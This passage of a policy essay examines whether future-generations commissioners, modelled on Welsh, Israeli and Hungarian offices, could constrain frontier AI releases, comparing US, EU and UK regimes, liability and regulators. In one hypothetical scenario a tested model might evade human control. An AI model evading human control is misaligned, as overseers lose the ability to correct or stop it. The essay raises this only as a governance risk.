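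**Citizens' panels**, suggested by the political scientist Graham Smith, would have ordinary people study an issue and help to shape the body's advice. The Israeli politicians who objected to an unelected expert lecturing them might find it harder to dismiss a panel of their own constituents. FDSD's *Political institutions and policymaking* also stresses the need for public participation in such bodies. But public support did not save Hungary's ombudsman, which campaign groups had fought for years to create, or Israel's commissioner, whose support grew after he took office.

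**Appointment by parliament** can protect a commissioner from ministers, but not from parliament itself. Hungary's parliament elected the ombudsman by a two-thirds majority and could remove him only by another. But it could change the office without removing him. In Israel, the Speaker didn't appoint a successor. A rule that keeps the old commissioner in office until a new one starts would make this tactic harder. A guaranteed budget would have helped the UK commission, at least until parliament changed the law.

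**A duty to answer**, as in Wales and Belgium, lets a body demand reasons while leaving the decision to elected politicians. Rose left the Belgian council out of his eight bodies because its members represent interest groups. But it meets his criteria for a strong body, and if it were included, two of four strong bodies would have survived.

The two survivors have only the mildest form of hard power. This fits the view that politicians will tolerate a body that makes them explain themselves but not one that can stop them. Marie Brousseau-Navarro, Wales's deputy commissioner, gave Kopča another reason to prefer advisory powers: public bodies speak more honestly to an office that cannot punish them. She thinks her office's greatest power is public criticism, but she was defending that office when she made both points.

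Even a body that could only demand answers might not have survived in Israel, where the sponsor of the repeal bill objected to the commissioner's public advice as well as his powers.

Parliaments could make the duty stricter without adding a veto. In Hungary, authorities had 30 days to respond when the ombudsman recommended a remedy, according to Rose and Hoffmann. Such a deadline would matter most when a government is about to do something it cannot undo, because an explanation afterwards is of little use.

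## Could a future-generations body constrain frontier AI?

On 22 September 2024 the UN's 193 member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which has a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact as annexes. The Declaration commits governments to safeguarding people not yet born, and one of the Compact's five objectives is better international governance of AI. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, points out that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two annexes.

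The proposed Global AI Foresight Network and Earth Stewardship Initiative would bring the two subjects together across international organisations. Their methods include horizon scanning, which means watching for new trends and gaps in the rules, and backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working back to the policies it would require. These methods help a government that lacks information, but they do much less when a government knows about a risk and does nothing, or when a company disagrees about the risk. The proposal also barely addresses how fragile these institutions are. Its table of national models includes Hungary's original ombudsman but omits the 2012 merger.

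Before the Declaration existed, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) proposed that it focus on four issues. Two of them, emerging technology and existential risk, would cover frontier AI. The paper also proposed a UN special envoy or high commissioner to speak for future people. It acknowledges that UN declarations mainly influence norms and agendas.

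The EU has a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, and adopted its first strategy on the subject on 5 March 2026 (European Commission, *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, 2026). In its account of long-term trends, the Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* treats AI mainly as a change in education, work and daily life that will widen opportunities but may make young people's careers less certain. The campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) complained that the strategy is short on concrete action.

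The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has gone further, concluding in his 2025 report that the Welsh public sector was not ready to use AI well or manage its risks, and that public bodies had not built AI into their well-being objectives. He recommended a commission on AI's effects on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure. The risks he named were discrimination, loss of privacy and emissions from data centres. These are real problems, but they concern how Wales uses AI rather than whether a company in California should release a more powerful model.

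Some British politicians do connect frontier AI with duties to future generations. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) presents regulation as a duty to future generations as well as to living citizens. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties have backed a call by ControlAI, a British non-profit, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They want a law rather than a future-generations commissioner.

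### Authority over companies and access to their information

Governments created future-generations bodies to influence public decisions, but private companies decide what frontier AI to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and all three are American or American-owned. Britain could ban a model from its market, but somebody abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital's computers.

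The United States can do a great deal alone to regulate frontier AI, so Yusuf and colleagues' claim that regulation must be global to be effective is too strong. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to remove public access to two of Anthropic's models. A future-generations body in Washington would achieve far more than one with the same powers in London.

A body would also need to know what the companies know. Hungary's ombudsman could get officials to measure the noise from a factory, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities from outside a data centre. Even heads of government have to ask the companies. Before calling for new safeguards in November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*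 (2026).

LawAI, a legal think tank, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Its managing director of US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, wants compulsory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate serious ones, and more information about the models companies use internally. Internal use matters because a company can use a model for AI research long before selling it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI development, a body that first hears of a model at its release may act too late.

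A British future-generations body could ask the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, to share its findings. But companies cooperate with the institute voluntarily, and they might tell it less if it had to pass everything on to an official who could campaign against them.

### One release under three sets of powers

Suppose an American company tells the British government that it will release a new frontier model in two weeks. The AI Security Institute has tested the model and cannot rule out that it would evade human control. A hypothetical UK Future Generations Commissioner asks the company to wait six months, and the company refuses. British law does not require approval to release a model.

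**With Welsh powers**, the Commissioner could review how the government and the institute had handled the model, but could not review the company, because it is not a public body. The review would also come too late to affect the release, which is only two weeks away. It might improve the government's handling of the next model, and public criticism might embarrass the company into waiting.

**With Israeli powers**, the Commissioner could ask for time to study a bill, but a company does not need a bill to release a model. He could copy Shlomo Shoham's tactic and threaten to hold up something else the government wants. In late 2026 that might be the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services and data centres. The threat would put pressure on ministers, but they have no general power to block the release either. They could only repeat his request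 to the company. Holding up the bill would also delay protection against cyberattacks, which more capable models make more likely.

**With Hungarian powers**, the Commissioner could suspend an official decision, but here the company makes the decision. A constitutional challenge would fail too, because British courts cannot annul an Act of Parliament. Sándor Fülöp could also take private companies to court for polluting, but a similar power would help the Commissioner only if the company had broken a law. If Parliament had made certain safety tests compulsory, he could sue a company that skipped them. Otherwise, he would have to show that the company had broken a more general law, such as one on data protection.

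The result changes if Parliament has already created a licensing system:

| Powers | Release needs no approval | Release needs a regulator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | Reviews the government's conduct, probably after the release | Can make the regulator explain its decision |
| Israeli | Can only delay unrelated bills | Still cannot delay the release, unless Parliament has to vote on approvals |
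| Hungarian | Can sue only over a breach of existing law | Can suspend the approval while investigating |

The Israeli and Hungarian powers to delay can be used only when the state has a decision to make. The Israeli power would be especially awkward, because the first thing the Commissioner could delay would be the bill to create a licensing system for frontier AI.

Even the Hungarian version would have a limited effect, because the company could release the model everywhere except Britain. British hospitals and security teams would then be without it while criminals abroad used it. A six-month delay would help only if the company used the time to make the model safer everywhere, or if larger countries also delayed its release.

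A commissioner with powers like Hungary's could also suspend planning permission for a new data centre. Walker's call for a pause on Welsh data centres concerns the same sort of decision. But blocking a data centre would not stop a model that already runs on computers elsewhere, and over time companies could build in another country.

### Where governments can intervene

**The United States** has something close to a licensing system, but no licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, notes that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

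Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The government finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

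Critics with different politics describe this as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it "de facto" preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues that this is the worst way to do it, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

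The informality would be a problem for a future-generations body too. An American official with Hungarian powers might have wanted to suspend the approval of GPT-5.6 in July. But if OpenAI had limited its release voluntarily, the government could say it had never made a formal decision, leaving the official nothing to suspend.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards are meant to protect companies and the public from the president. They would also help people who thought a restriction too weak, if the law let them challenge decisions to allow a release as well as decisions to stop one.

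**The European Union's** AI Act gives the Commission considerable power over models, although it does not require them to be approved in advance. Companies must notify the Commission about models that pose a "systemic risk", including any trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and tell the company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

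This gives the EU the best existing opening to represent future generations. A panel of independent scientists can already send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the EU could give a future-generations body the same right. Micallef is a member of the Commission, which enforces the Act, but he shares responsibility for its decisions and so is a poor substitute for an independent critic.

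**The United Kingdom** still relies mostly on cooperation. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
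4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four mentions future generations, although the first would protect them if it worked. Burnham has asked companies to be open, but the announcement does not oblige them to do anything. Governments that regulate AI very differently would also have to agree to the compact.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, but such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. In late 2026, then, there would still be no approval for the imaginary Commissioner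 to suspend.

### Speed and expertise

Twelve days passed between OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the report that the administration had approved a wider one. In Hungary, authorities had 30 days just to answer the ombudsman. A body that wanted to influence such a decision would need to start work before the company announced the model.

Deciding which releases should require a review is also hard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that companies update their models almost weekly. Reviewers would immediately fall behind if they had to review every update, but if they reviewed none, a company could get a modest model approved and then improve it without another review. Ball therefore prefers to regulate the companies that develop frontier AI, including their internal use of models and their security, instead of each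 model.

Any deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewers miss it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a US government institute to evaluate the most capable models before release. If the institute missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the company could go ahead without penalty. This would protect companies from an inefficient office, but a government could weaken the safeguard by underfunding the institute. If companies instead had to wait until the review was finished, a government could block a release by doing nothing.

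A future-generations body could not afford to compete with the AI Security Institute for researchers, so it would have to rely on the Institute's results. The latest British budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, about 300 times what the Welsh Commissioner's office receives in a year. Only part of that money is for testing models, and it may cover several years.

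Relying on them need not be a weakness, because a commissioner can ask why a minister ignored the tests without repeating them. But experts disagree, and a body without its own scientists would struggle to tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one. The institute has said that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend. Taken alone, that is a reason to object to every frontier model, so it cannot help a commissioner choose between them.

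### Pressure from companies and governments

OpenAI agrees that democratic governments, not companies, should decide how fast AI develops. But it does not want the evaluators to approve or block a release. The company would have to publish the evaluators' findings and its own response, and would then decide whether to release. This is close to the Welsh duty to answer, applied to a private company.

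OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping that decision, but its worry about a single gatekeeper is reasonable. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. A commissioner who could impose a six-month delay would also attract lobbying for this kind of favoritism. Companies that could not build a better model than a competitor's might try to delay it by claiming to be concerned for future generations.

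The body would also face pressure from its own government. Burnham will chair the new Cabinet committee on AI, which has to pursue the technology's opportunities as well as manage its dangers. Earlier governments ended or weakened future-generations bodies over much smaller conflicts than one about the country's most important new industry. A British commissioner whose budget depended on ministers would be unlikely to keep the job after blocking a model they wanted.

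### What future people would want

Future people would probably want protection from permanent harm, but they would also want cures for diseases and the wealth that AI might bring. A proxy who objected to a release would therefore have to decide how much delay future people would accept for a given gain in safety. Micallef has said that the hardest part of drafting the EU's strategy was agreeing on what intergenerational fairness means, according to the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*.

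A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for T years, unless its release causes permanent harm that wipes out the benefit. The probability of this is p. Waiting D years would lose D years of benefit but lower the probability to q. Waiting is better if

(1 − q)(T − D) > (1 − p)T

If the risk is 2% and the benefit would last 1,000 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk below about 1.9%. If the benefit would last only 50 years, the same delay would at best break even, and only by eliminating the risk entirely. A representative of people living centuries from now should therefore accept delays that a representative of only the next two generations would reject.

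The calculation leaves out everything people value that does not depend on AI. Extinction would destroy that too, which strengthens the case for waiting. But the calculation also assumes that the delay lowers the risk. If the company spends the year waiting for permission and changes nothing, q equals p and future people lose a year. If a more careless competitor takes the lead in the meantime, q could be higher than p. A British delay could easily have either result, since most development happens elsewhere.

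People alive now or born soon would lose most from a delay, such as a child born in 2035 with a disease that AI might have helped to cure by then. Whether the cure came in 2040 or 2041 would make little difference to somebody born in 2300. A proxy who favoured delay would often favour distant generations over nearer ones, though the office is supposed to represent both.

A proxy's case is stronger when a decision is irreversible. Most leading companies keep their models on their own computers, so they can withdraw them, as Anthropic had to in June. If a company instead publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and nobody can get the copies back. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. He thinks the benefits of open models probably outweighed the extra risks when he wrote, but that this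 could change. A future-generations body could reasonably ask a company to wait longer before publishing the weights of its strongest model than before offering the same model through a website.

### Regulators, safety institutes and liability

Other institutions already do, or could do, most of what people might want a future-generations body to do about AI:

| Institution | Power over companies | When it acts | Main gap for future people |
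|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Whatever the law provides, such as inspections and fines | Before and after release | May concentrate on harms that living people complain about |
| AI Security Institute | None, since companies cooperate voluntarily | Mostly before release | Answers to ministers |
| Liability law | Courts can order compensation | After harm | There may be nobody left to sue or to pay |
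| Future-generations body | None, without a new law | Mostly around government decisions | Has to guess what future people want |

A regulator comes closest to meeting the practical conditions, because it could demand information and its approvals would create the missing decision point. Lord Holmes of Richmond has proposed a more modest version, an AI Authority. According to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, it would make sure that existing regulators took a consistent approach and look for gaps between them.

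Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might make the certifiers faster and better, but companies would have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Ball proposes safeguards against this, but future people would still depend on how strictly the government supervised the certifiers.

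An advantage of liability law is that a court does not need to predict which model will be dangerous. The threat of paying compensation gives the company, which knows its own model best, a reason to be careful. But this threat weakens as the possible damage grows, so liability works worst for the harms that matter most to future generations. A company worth £500 billion that risks causing £5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and human extinction would leave no one to claim compensation.

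The AI Security Institute has the expertise, and its November warning shows that it is willing to be blunt. It gave that warning in a letter to the Prime Minister and published the letter at his request. A future prime minister might prefer to keep such a letter private. An independent commissioner could publish without permission, a safeguard that neither the institute nor liability law provides. An independent regulator could do so too, if Parliament created one.

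### A modest role

A future-generations body could still be useful if it watched the government instead of trying to stop companies. It could do three jobs that existing or former bodies have done in other fields.

The first would be to audit the government's AI policy. Hale and colleagues describe the kind of failure an auditor might catch. Before Covid-19 the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics, and the world probably spent little more than twice that. Some projections put the lasting economic cost of the pandemic above $50 trillion, roughly 250 times a decade of global spending at that rate. Scientists knew enough about the yearly risk to justify spending more, even though nobody could have predicted the date. An auditor would not need to know which AI model would cause trouble to ask whether the Treasury had made the same mistake about AI.

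A second job for the commissioner would be to ask questions that ministers have to answer. This duty to answer would work best before an irreversible decision, such as allowing a company to publish the weights of an unusually dangerous model. If the government had to give its reasons first, officials would at least have to consider permanent harm, and the public could judge those reasons. Parliament could also adopt OpenAI's idea that companies should publish evaluators' findings and their own response, and require companies to answer the commissioner's questions in the same document.

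The third would be to take a regulator or minister to court for ignoring a legal duty. English courts already let campaign groups bring many such cases, so the right itself would add little. But a commissioner would have a public budget and better access to official documents, and would not need to attract donors. As in Wales, a judge could more easily decide whether a regulator had carried out a required test than whether a release was fair to people in 2150.

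There are reasonable arguments against creating even this. If dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, as some forecasters expect, living people have strong reason to demand protection for themselves, and Britain already has an institute that is warning the Prime Minister. Another office would compete for the same few experts. Its supporters can reply that living people may accept a small chance of extinction in return for getting medical cures sooner, and that nobody at the institute has the job of objecting to that trade-off. The office's value would depend on whether it could persuade ministers where the institute could not.

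The office might also make people feel safer than they are. A government could appoint a commissioner, promise to consider every recommendation and let companies carry on as before. The Welsh public bodies that critics accuse of "future-generations washing" at least have legal duties, whereas AI companies in Britain would have none that the commissioner could enforce.

Parliament could reduce this danger by first passing a law on frontier AI that requires testing and incident reports and makes somebody responsible for approving or restricting models. A future-generations body could then question and challenge real decisions. If Parliament created the body first, its most useful recommendation would probably be to pass that law.
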